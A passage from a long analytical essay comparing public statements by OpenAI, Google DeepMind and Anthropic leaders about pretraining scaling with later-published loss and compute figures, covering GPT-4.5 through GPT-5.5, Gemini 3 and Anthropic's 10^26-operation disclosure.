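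Altman probably meant only that OpenAI had enough compute to train the best model its data could support. It could still lack the compute to serve that model to hundreds of millions of people, or to train one ten times larger. The remark was also good publicity. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* pointed out that it came after Microsoft had lost its status as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In February OpenAI had wanted customers to be patient about a chip shortage, but by April it had a reason to look well supplied.

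In the video, the team also said that the conclusions researchers draw from scaling laws depend heavily on the metric they choose, and that the team itself used perplexity on held-out text. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that the team had moved away from public benchmarks because models trained on the whole internet have often seen the questions. So by April 2025 OpenAI was already relying on the measure it would publish nineteen months later, and had decided that public benchmarks, which were all outsiders had, were a poor guide.

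### GPT-5 and Epoch AI's estimate

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" and "a unified system" that decides when to answer quickly and when to think for longer. Earlier whole-number models in the series had used about a hundred times the training compute of the previous generation. On that pattern, GPT-5 should have used around ten times as much as GPT-4.5.

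The research institute Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (26 September 2025) that GPT-5 had very likely used less. The article cites no figure from OpenAI for GPT-5's compute, and its argument is mostly economic.

Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, they found methods that made tripling post-training compute help at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, for far less money. Epoch estimated that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a GPT-4.5-style model has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, it would need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, so the final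 run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

OpenAI could have added the new post-training to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a small model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the specially made training tasks. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at it. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch wasn't sure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller one to imitate it.

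The dollar figures are the weakest part of the argument. Epoch expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost around $500 million to train. That is hard to reconcile with the $200 million figure. Epoch also says the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The conclusion holds without exact figures, as long as the saving was large and OpenAI took advantage of it.

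OpenAI's loss figures, which Epoch hadn't seen, support Epoch's conclusion. GPT-5.2, released about four months after GPT-5, had a loss close to GPT-4's by thezvi's reading of the chart, while GPT-4.5's was clearly lower. A higher loss on the same text means that a model was pretrained with fewer operations or a worse recipe. OpenAI's recipes are unlikely to have become worse since GPT-4.5, so GPT-5.2 was probably pretrained with fewer operations than GPT-4.5.

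Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 counted only the final training run. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In December 2025, Chen said that more of OpenAI's compute went into exploratory research than into training the models it released. The final run is also hard to define. If GPT-4.5 wrote some of the text that GPT-5 trained on, part of GPT-4.5's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

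OpenAI described GPT-5 in terms of reasoning. The day before Epoch's article, Chen and Pachocki discussed how they had combined fast replies with long reasoning, and why RL kept surprising sceptics, on *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a podcast by the investment firm a16z. In February Chen had told Kantrowitz that GPT-5 might combine "a lot of these things", with pretraining as one of two axes. Judging by GPT-5.2's loss, OpenAI didn't scale pretraining beyond GPT-4.5 in any GPT-5 model it released that year.

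Epoch also forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because RL would soon stop producing gains from little additional compute. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in about eight months, and tripling it after that would take as much compute as tripling pretraining. OpenAI's base models did begin to improve again in 2026, as this reasoning implies, though the company hasn't published how much compute they used.

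### Late 2025: Chen and the SemiAnalysis claim

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and many observers credited its pretraining. Palazzolo wrote in The Information (*Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess*) that the model had "lit a fire under OpenAI" and Altman.

SemiAnalysis published the most damaging version of the comparison on 28 November, in an article about Google's TPU chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's leading researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that led to a "broadly deployed" new frontier model. They said this showed how significant a technical hurdle Google had overcome.

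SemiAnalysis cites no source for the sentence. Elsewhere in the article it readily takes credit for its scoops on chip orders and says when it told clients about them, but it doesn't say whether this claim came from people at OpenAI, from estimates or from the public record of releases. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and it argued in this article that the market had underrated Google's chips, so a setback at a large Nvidia customer supported its argument.

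The claim also depends on its qualifiers. OpenAI had finished a very large pretraining run after GPT-4o and sold the result, GPT-4.5, to paying users, so the claim is true only if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as broadly deployed, or as successful, or as a frontier model. That reading is defensible, because OpenAI itself had briefly said GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model and had doubted from the start that it would keep selling developers access to the model. But some people shortened the claim to "OpenAI hasn't managed a pretraining run since GPT-4o", which is false.

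With its qualifiers, the claim is consistent with the flat stretch of the loss chart from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, but the chart can't confirm the implied reason. Dylan Patel had said in June that OpenAI lacked the chips for a larger run, which is different from attempting one and failing. His firm's November article attributes the problem to a technical hurdle and doesn't mention the chip shortage. He may have learned something in between, since the Texas data centre was due to open during those months.

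In a 1 December interview for Core Memory, the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out, Chen said OpenAI had spent the last half year "supercharging our pre-training efforts" (Chen 2025, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*). He said he and Pachocki had been "building that muscle" and assembling "a really superstar team", and he felt that OpenAI could now go head-to-head with Gemini 3 "easily on pre-training". He also said OpenAI had internal models that matched Gemini 3 and would release them soon, with better ones to follow. The interviewer later described him as very optimistic about what OpenAI had "cracked" in pretraining.

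Chen's remark about spending six months building a muscle implies that OpenAI's pretraining was weak around June 2025, a few months after GPT-4.5 and before GPT-5 went on sale. In February he had presented pretraining as a method that was working as predicted, but by December he was describing it as an area that had needed new people and attention. This supports SemiAnalysis's account of the condition of OpenAI's pretraining in mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether any particular run had failed.

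Whether OpenAI could match Gemini 3 "easily" is harder to judge, because Google hasn't published a comparable loss. GPT-5.2, released that same month, had a loss near GPT-4's, so if Chen had that model in mind, its strength came from post-training. The first released model with a clear improvement in loss was GPT-5.3, early in 2026. If he meant that one, he was right that better pretraining was coming, but he described it in the present tense a couple of months before the model's release.

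### GPT-5.5 and the "retrained base model"

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known inside the company as "Spud", on 23 April 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told reporters it was "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. On a podcast, he called it the result of two years of research and, "in many ways", "a beginning point", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

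Natural 20 (2026), a newsletter, quotes Pachocki as saying on the launch call, "I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow." He promised "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term.

The newsletter's author found this astonishing, since those two years had produced o1, o3, GPT-5 and several generations of Claude. Epoch's capability index supports him, because the acceleration Epoch dates to April 2024 begins at the start of Pachocki's two years. The remark makes much more sense as a description of OpenAI's base models. GPT-4's loss in 2023 was about 0.91, and GPT-5.5's three years later was roughly 0.88, if thezvi is right that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Pachocki didn't say what he was measuring, but he later argued for loss as a shared measure, so it's reasonable to guess that he meant loss here too.

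The most repeated claim about GPT-5.5 was that it was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* states this as fact in both its headline and its text. The article attributes its claims about speed, token use, safety testing and price to OpenAI, but attributes this one to nobody. Axios, which covered Brockman's briefing, doesn't mention a retrained base model, and neither does Natural 20's much longer summary of the launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* leads with what the model can do at work and says that it isn't slower than its predecessor. The claim may well have come from someone at OpenAI who briefed reporters, but no named person or company document supports it, so it counts as press reporting rather than a statement by OpenAI.

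It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chart. thezvi finds that base models improved from GPT-5.3 onward, two versions before GPT-5.5. RL doesn't lower a base model's loss, so OpenAI must have changed something in pretraining before GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 doesn't look like a fresh start on the chart either, because its loss was about the same as that of a model fourteen months older.

The word "fully" might resolve the first difficulty, because a developer can improve a base model by continuing to pretrain it on new text, a stage many engineers call mid-training. tmychow lists one such method, training on higher-quality or differently distributed data, among the techniques behind the strong smaller models of 2024. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3, the loss would fall even though the model was only partly retrained. It would fall most on the kind of text OpenAI added, which may have been code.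 OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5.3 for programming, called Codex, and measures its loss on code.

Cost might resolve the second. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood. Natural 20 lists GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, a fifteenth and a fifth as much. Reaching the same loss in a model cheap enough to be OpenAI's flagship would be a big achievement, but it wouldn't show up on a chart of loss by date. The price also explains why the two models fared so differently, since OpenAI could put GPT-5.5 through long RL and serve it to millions of people.

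Prices are an imperfect guide to how models are built, though. Nvidia told Axios that its new chips cut the cost of running models such as GPT-5.5 by up to 35 times per token, which is more than enough to explain the price difference. So GPT-5.5 might be a smaller model than GPT-4.5 with a better recipe, or a model of similar size on better hardware. It could even be GPT-4.5's base model with extensive RL on top, in which case the line about full retraining would be wrong. Equal loss is compatible with all of these, and OpenAI hasn't published the size or training compute of either model.

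GPT-5.5's price suggests that it is a larger model than GPT-5.4. It cost exactly twice as much per token. Brockman argued that it used about 40% fewer output tokens for the same programming task, but at double the price that output still costs about 20% more. OpenAI told The Next Web that most work would cost less in total. Those two figures don't show this, though it may be true where GPT-5.5 succeeds at the first attempt. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, and would hardly have doubled its price unless the new model was more expensive to run or clearly better.

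The account that fits the most evidence is that GPT-5.3 was partly retrained and GPT-5.5 was a new, larger model that reached about GPT-4.5's quality for much less money. Even so, the headline is misleading about timing. Readers thought OpenAI's pretraining recovered with GPT-5.5, and SemiAnalysis's own podcast called the company "finally back on the frontier", according to The Transcript Desk's summary, *GPT 5.5 vs Claude 4.7*. But GPT-5.5 only brought OpenAI's main product to the loss that the abandoned GPT-4.5 had already reached. OpenAI improved on that loss with later models, beginning with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model Mustafa Suleyman places near 0.82. Brockman's description of GPT-5.5 as a "beginning point" now looks more accurate than his "new class of intelligence".

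### What OpenAI said and what it could see

Setting the statements beside the figures OpenAI published later shows a pattern in their timing.

| Date | Statement | OpenAI's base models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Chen: "the same returns" from scaling | GPT-4.5 at 0.876, the lowest loss so far |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.5 team: data is now the limit | o3 at 0.902 |
| December 2025 | Chen: can match Gemini 3 "easily" | GPT-5.2 near GPT-4's 0.91 |
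| April 2026 | Pachocki: two "surprisingly slow" years | GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-4.5 |
| November 2026 | Pachocki publishes the chart | GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761, an internal model at 0.732 |

In February 2025, when OpenAI had just made its best base model, it described pretraining as a success. In December, when its flagship's loss was hardly better than GPT-4's, Chen talked about a rebuilt team and models still to come. Pachocki called the previous two years slow only once improvement had started, when saying so made the coming models sound more exciting. By June 2026 Chen was explaining on the Latent Space podcast, in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), why pretraining wasn't dead. In a clip that traeai reposted, he said that OpenAI had always found a technique that "helps you break past the boundary". He had not mentioned any boundary when Kantrowitz asked him about a wall sixteen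 months earlier.

None of these statements is clearly false. Chen's confidence in December proved justified within months, and Pachocki's promise of very large improvements came true on the measure he probably had in mind. Because the speakers had access to the figures, they were well informed and could choose when to make each admission. In late 2025, outsiders trying to learn how OpenAI's pretraining was going had Chen's assurance and an unsourced sentence from SemiAnalysis, which was the better guide to the models available at that point.

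## Google DeepMind on the gains in Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI's Mark Chen claimed to match it "easily on pre-training". On launch day Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the leaders of the Gemini project, said on X that the gains came from improvements in both pretraining and post-training, and that scaling was not over.

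Vinyals could see Google's internal measurements, so he was well placed to know how much pretraining had contributed, but he published none of them. Readers had to guess what his adjectives referred to, and two of them reached opposite conclusions about how Google had made the gain.

### Vinyals's post

Kellogg's *Evidence that Gemini 3 is very large* reproduces Vinyals's post in full. On pre-training, Vinyals rejected "the popular belief that scaling is over", which he said he had discussed in a NeurIPS talk with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le. (He dated the talk to 2025, but that year's conference hadn't happened yet, so he must have meant Sutskever's talk of December 2024.) He wrote that the team had delivered "a drastic jump", that the difference between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 was "as big as we've ever seen", and that there were "No walls in sight!" He called post-training a "total greenfield"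 with plenty of room for better algorithms, and said that algorithmic improvements there had helped 3.0 too.

Sutskever had said that compute was growing while the supply of text was not, which is different from saying that scaling was over. Vinyals's post doesn't mention data. To answer Sutskever, Vinyals would have had to say where Google found more data, or that it had managed without more. Jeff Dean came nearer to an answer a few weeks later, when he said that Gemini had trained on only part of the available video.

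Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is a better reply to Sutskever than the post is, because it gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, a month after his talk. Google therefore had to train on nearly the same internet that he had described as past its peak. If pretraining improved as much as Vinyals claimed, "peak data" didn't prevent large gains. Sutskever could accept this, since he also thought that existing data could take AI further.

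Vinyals did not say what he had measured when he called the jump drastic. He may have meant that the base model had a much lower loss on held-out text, that the new recipe reached a given loss with much less compute, or that the base model scored much higher on benchmarks before any post-training. His label suggests that he was comparing base models, but "2.5" and "3.0" are the names of finished products, and outsiders could compare only those.

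If he meant loss, "as big as we've ever seen" is a strong claim. With the 2020 exponent, Google would have needed about 13.5 times the compute, better methods, or some of both to match the fall in loss from an earlier tenfold increase. Even a record fall would not test the scaling law unless Google also disclosed the compute it used and the loss it had predicted.

If he meant benchmark scores, the size of the jump depends on how you measure it. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes Google's comparison from a document the company then took down. Google's launch post gives the same Gemini 3 scores for three of the five tests below. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

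| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gain over 2.5 Pro (points) | Share of 2.5 Pro's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 4.9 | 31.1 | 17.6 | 26.2 | 28% |
| MathArena Apex (contest maths) | 0.5 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 23% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 21.6 | 37.5 | 26.5 | 15.9 | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 88.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 7.0 | 58% |
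| GPQA Diamond (science) | 86.4 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 5.5 | 40% |

Scores on the puzzles and the hardest maths rose by the most points, but errors fell by the largest share on the two tests with the smallest point gains. An engineer could call the gain in any of these rows a drastic jump, depending on the scale chosen.

The products compared in all five rows had also been trained with RL. GPT-5.1 came within a point of Gemini 3 on AIME, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was still near GPT-4's when it released GPT-5.2 a month later. Scores like these can rise without a better base model, so they don't measure how much of Google's gain came from pretraining.

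Google's engineers have better tests, but their design could exaggerate a jump. According to the attendee's notes on Dean's session at NeurIPS 2025, Dean said that Google revises its internal benchmarks with each iteration of Gemini. He said the team was most comfortable with tests where the model scored between 5% and 30%, because a score near zero is hard to improve. A score in that range also has a lot of room to rise. If Vinyals was comparing scores on such tests, each generation's jump may have been measured on different questions, which would make his "ever" a weaker claim than it seems.

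Vinyals's "No walls in sight!" is a forecast based on one good result. That result is consistent with a working scaling law, with better data, or with a long list of engineering improvements that will eventually run out. Vinyals reported that Google's last run had gone well, but his post is weaker evidence for the scaling law itself, because it contains neither a scaling-law prediction nor a figure for compute.

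### Hassabis: between zero and exponential

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and is chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more cautious than Vinyals. The Decoder reported that he said at the launch that bigger models brought "diminishing returns". He said people hear that phrase and think progress must be either zero or exponential, when there is a lot of room in between. He thought the investment was "still well worth doing" and the return on it extremely good.

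Hassabis went into more detail in December on Google DeepMind's podcast, in an episode that appears as StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025). The mathematician Hannah Fry asked him how Gemini 3 could lead on so many benchmarks when people had expected scaling to hit a wall. Hassabis answered that Google had "never really seen any wall as such". He said that new versions no longer doubled performance on every benchmark, as they perhaps had "three, four years ago", but that the improvements were significant and he had seen no slowdown in them.

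Hassabis's account is hard to reconcile with Vinyals's if both men meant benchmarks. If early generations doubled their scores and recent ones don't, the step to Gemini 3 can't be as big as any before it. The two accounts are consistent if Vinyals was talking only about Gemini models, since the first Gemini dates from December 2023 and Hassabis was thinking of 2021 and 2022. They are also consistent if Vinyals meant loss or compute efficiency. Either way, "as big as we've ever seen" applies only to a few recent generations or to a measure the public has never seen.

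Hassabis told Fry that Google didn't feel constrained by the amount of human knowledge on the internet, and that the bigger problem was reliably using what models had already learned. If data ran short, he said, models could generate more, especially in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. Amodei had made much the same argument a year earlier, and both versions have the same limit outside fields where answers can be verified this way.

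At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis conceded that there was "some truth" in the worry about data running out (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). But he said developers had been able to "wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data", and that Google was still finding gains in pretraining, post-training and reasoning. He saw "plenty of headroom" in known techniques, though he leaned towards thinking that artificial general intelligence, a system with all of a human's cognitive abilities, would need one or two further breakthroughs, for instance in memory or in learning after release.

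In the same interview, Hassabis said that when he talked about scaling up, "that also involves innovation". He had told Fry that about half of Google's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, as if they were separate. If scaling includes innovation, it continues as long as models improve through any mixture of size and new ideas, and almost nothing short of complete stagnation could show that it had stopped. Vinyals may have used the word as loosely. Neither man's remarks establish whether ten times the compute still produces the predicted fall in loss.

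Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that "we were never questioning" whether progress was tailing off, and that the public debate had puzzled him. Yet in late 2024 Bloomberg's sources had described the next Gemini as a disappointment, and Pichai, Hassabis's boss, had said that the easy gains were over. Perhaps the disappointment was with one model and did not lead to doubts about the method. But Hassabis's account also suited a company that had just taken the lead.

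Hassabis's explanation of Gemini 3's gains also reflects Google's interest. He told Fry that other companies had "had slower progress, shall we say", and that he liked it when the terrain got harder, because world-class engineering would then no longer be enough without world-class research, which was Google's speciality. Pichai had made the same case in 2024. The view that scaling still works but needs invention suits Google better than either extreme, since Google also owns the chips and the data centres. That doesn't make the view false, and Hassabis went somewhat against his own interest by admitting diminishing returns on launch day.

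### What the pretraining team did

Sebastian Borgeaud, who led the pretraining of Gemini 3, gave his first podcast interview about the model to Matt Turck. He had worked on several of DeepMind's earlier language models, including Chinchilla, the source of the rule of thumb of about twenty tokens of training text per parameter. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes him as saying, "I think we're really building a system at this point." He meant that the neural network was only one part of the work. Between 150 and 200 people worked on pretraining every day, across data, the model, infrastructure and evaluation.

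Borgeaud described the gain as the sum of many incremental improvements. Dean gave a similar account at NeurIPS. According to the attendee's notes, he said that Gemini 3 was still a transformer and that its innovations were many small ideas combined, each worth perhaps 3%, 5% or 8%. He said the team had tested the ideas one by one in small experiments. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's developer platform, also said that small pretraining gains compound.

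Modest gains can compound into a drastic jump. It is unclear from the notes what Dean's percentages measured. If they were gains in compute efficiency that multiplied cleanly, about fourteen ideas worth 5% each would double the efficiency of pretraining, and about 47 would have the same effect as ten times the compute. A team of nearly two hundred people could plausibly find that many in one model generation. In practice, gains overlap, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team would need more ideas than this.

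Discussing research taste, Borgeaud, the pretraining lead, said a team has a limited budget of complexity, and that he would often choose a slightly worse version of an idea because it was simpler. He was therefore leaving some gains unused on purpose, to keep the next model easier to improve. This supports Vinyals's optimism, because it suggests that the team was thinking about further rounds of improvement and still had gains left to use.

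These accounts support Vinyals's claim that pretraining improved a great deal, but they attribute the improvement to better methods, which can lower the loss even if compute stays the same. If they are right, Gemini 3 is evidence for the kind of progress that Magic claimed and that Patel and Han measured on small models, and only indirect evidence that larger training runs produce better models.

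Borgeaud also said that pretraining was moving into a data-limited regime, in which compute grows faster than the supply of good text and research focuses on learning more from each token. The GPT-4.5 team had expected the same shift. Borgeaud, who had just run the pretraining that Vinyals was celebrating, was partly conceding Sutskever's point. His view also seems to conflict with Hassabis's remark that Google wasn't constrained by the internet, but Hassabis may have been describing the present and Borgeaud a trend that was already shaping his team's choices.

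### One trillion parameters or five

Google did not publish a parameter count for Gemini 3, and within two days some people had inferred that it was the same size as its predecessor and others that it was much bigger.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) wrote in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage* on 20 November that Gemini 3 had improved massively on Gemini 2.5 with the same number of parameters, one trillion. He considered this the best evidence since OpenAI's o1 that scaling up pretraining still improves models, given better algorithms and more powerful computers, and concluded that the scaling laws were intact. He gave no source for either model's parameter count.

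Even if the count is right, it is evidence against Tunguz's conclusion. Returns diminish when a developer adds data without making the model bigger, so a record jump at constant size would come mostly from the training recipe. Tunguz partly acknowledges this when he mentions better algorithms.

Tunguz's comparison with o1 fails too, because that model's gains came from RL and longer reasoning, with no change in pretraining loss. He then extended the argument to Nvidia, expecting the extra power of its newest chips to lead directly to better models, but Google trained Gemini 3 on its own chips, called TPUs. He also cited Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $51 billion in a quarter, but that shows only what its customers expected from scaling, and their expectations could be wrong.

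Tim Kellogg, a commentator on Bluesky, argued in the thread that reproduces Vinyals's post that Gemini 3 was "indeed a much larger model". He cited the post itself, though Vinyals mentions neither size nor parameters in it. He also recalled, without quoting it, a remark Hassabis made a month or two earlier that a new whole number in the version means scaling by an order of magnitude and a new decimal means more RL. Finally, he cited Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, which had found that among models whose parameters are public, larger ones answer factual questions more accurately. The firm reasoned that Gemini 3's very high accuracy suggested a very large model.

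This is better evidence than Tunguz had. Larger models can store more obscure facts, and OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on questions about them. Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, as a leading score. But the correlation comes from other companies' models, and Google may train on different and better text, so a smaller Google model could know as much. Artificial Analysis also found that size did not predict how often a model made things up.

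The parameter counts people attached to the inference were much less certain. An anonymous account on X had estimated 7.5 trillion by assuming that Google's chips could handle 4-bit numbers, a compact format that lets more parameters fit in the same memory. There was no evidence that the latest TPU supported this format. Dropping the assumption lowered the estimate by a third, to about 5 trillion, a figure Kellogg passed on within a day.

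A single figure for the size of Gemini 3 Pro might not settle much. The model is a mixture of experts, and Google DeepMind explains in the model card that this design separates a model's total capacity from the cost of serving a token. Two models with the same total capacity can differ greatly in the compute they use, and Kellogg was right that a fast model needn't be small. Google also keeps internal models that it doesn't intend to release, and it distils larger models into smaller ones, so the size of a product may be a poor guide to the largest run behind it.

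The same post was taken as proof both that Google had kept the model's size constant and that it had greatly increased it. The increase is more likely, because a measured correlation supports it and it fits the naming rule. If so, the jump that Vinyals described may just have been a normal return on a bigger run, which would support the scaling law without proving that it held exactly.

### What Google has published

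Google made two claims in its model card that are firmer than anything in the post. It said that Gemini 3 Pro "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which means that Google pretrained it from scratch. Nobody at OpenAI made the equivalent claim about GPT-5.5 under their own name. Google also said that changes in architecture contributed to the improvement over earlier families. Vinyals doesn't mention architecture, though it fits under his heading of pretraining.

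The model card gives no parameter count, training compute or pretraining loss. It lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data. Among the sources for training as a whole, it also lists licensed material, data from users of Google's products and AI-generated text. Google doesn't say how much came from each source, so readers can't tell whether AI-generated text did much to make up for the data shortage that Sutskever described.

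Later documents add little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card says that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier card for its architecture and training data. This matches the naming rule that Kellogg attributed to Hassabis, and it makes any gains in 3.1 poor evidence about new pretraining. Google's summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) repeats the January 2025 cutoff and uses a form that sorts video into three bands, the highest being more than a million hours. These bands are too wide to show whether the data grew between generations.

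In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Google's Kilpatrick warned that a team that keeps pushing up its benchmark scores ends up optimising for the tests themselves and may even leak the questions into its training data. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, added that developers learn what is needed only when people use the model.

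The best outside support for Vinyals came from rivals. Chen, who had no reason to flatter Google, treated Gemini 3 as the standard to match in pretraining. The researcher Nathan Lambert repeated what he called "recurring frontier lab gossip" that OpenAI had added excellent RL to weaker pretraining, while Google's pretraining was spectacular. OpenAI's loss chart later supported the part about OpenAI. Sutskever's remark that Gemini had got more out of pretraining is weaker support than it appears, because he said he was relying on Twitter, where Vinyals had posted.

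Google's claim that the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any before it still lacks a number. The losses published in late 2026 came from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and none is for a Gemini model. Google could produce a figure as Microsoft did, by running a base model on OpenAI's test text, though with a different tokenizer it would have to report bits per byte. Losses for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 base models on the same text would show the size of the jump, and losses for earlier generations would show whether it was as big as any before.

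## Anthropic on scaling, compute and delaying a run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next pretraining run. Four days later Anthropic published a figure about its training runs, an upper limit that covered only "most" of that year's models. The figure was small given that Amodei had spent two years forecasting that frontier AI would cost billions of dollars.

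### Amodei's forecasts

In November 2024 Amodei called continued scaling a bet. He explained the economics behind it in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently cost little to train. To illustrate the scaling laws, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding better methods, and he guessed that these cut the cost of a given quality by a factor of about four each year. Occasionally developers find something new to scale. Until 2023 they had mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they added RL on chains of thought, where budgets were still so small that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains.

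Amodei argued that companies spend more on training when it gets cheaper, because a smarter model is so valuable that they put the savings into building one. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

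In the essay, Amodei argued for strict American controls on chip exports to China. If a few thousand chips were enough to build a leading model, the controls would achieve little. His cost forecast therefore supported his case for the controls, though he had made similar forecasts before DeepSeek's release.

In February 2026, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that pretraining was still bringing gains and that RL now scaled in the same way, with scores on many kinds of task rising steadily with the logarithm of training time. If he is right, the choice between pretraining and RL depends mostly on which is cheaper at the margin. Anthropic hasn't published the RL curves, so outsiders have only his description. He also said Anthropic didn't buy as much compute as his optimism seemed to justify because the bill could bankrupt the company if revenue arrived even a year later than forecast. Limiting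 its purchases for this reason gives Anthropic a strong motive to make its training runs efficient.

By September 2026, Amodei no longer presented fast progress mainly as something to bet on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that developers had to improve their models more slowly, partly because of how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. He added that progress would still seem fast. He would have had little reason to ask for a slowdown if he had expected pretraining and RL to stall soon.

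### "Most" models under 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, gave the number in a post on X, and Jared Kaplan gave it in his article on pretraining loss. Both had worked on the 2020 paper that established the scaling law. McCandlish wrote that people overestimate the compute that goes into Claude. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less.

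According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that algorithms had improved so quickly over the past few years that they accounted for most of the growth in capability, which made total training compute a much poorer guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. He thought that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model, with no limit on the speed of its internal research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it.

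This doesn't contradict the scaling law, because Kaplan was comparing models with different recipes. A larger run with the newest recipe should be better still.

"Most" refers to a count of models, and Anthropic's 2026 releases included small ones such as Haiku 5.5. The words about pushing the frontier mean that at least some strong models were under the limit, but McCandlish didn't name them. In a LessWrong thread started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of commercial models, pointed out that the wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having exceeded the limit. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that several earlier Opus models were probably under it. If so, the disclosure doesn't describe the models with the lowest losses on Anthropic's chart.

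It doesn't describe unreleased models either. Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest loss, from November, was the strongest one Anthropic was using inside the company.

The count appears to include RL. backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified this on X when people asked. A figure for pretraining alone could leave out much of the compute used for a model with a long RL phase. If the count does include RL, it also limits how much RL these models can have had, so Kaplan's remark that RL still needs a great deal of compute must refer mainly to experiments or to the models above the line.

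The compute behind synthetic data is harder to count because, as Epoch AI pointed out in its article on GPT-5, a larger model may have written the data. Nesov thinks it possible that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and a student took 0.7 × 10^26. The student alone is under the limit, but the two together took 3.7 × 10^26. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student would be unfair if the teacher trained several students and was also a product itself, so there is no single correct total. McCandlish's figure covers only the training of one model, which is the amount relevant to the laws. It doesn't show how much compute another company would need to reach the same quality without a model like Mythos to learn from.

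The same problem affects models that share a base. Nesov infers from the loss charts that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining existing base models on more text and release the results under new names. An accurate total for the later release would include everything the earlier one had received, but neither man's statement makes clear whether Anthropic counted this way.

### What 10^26 operations cost

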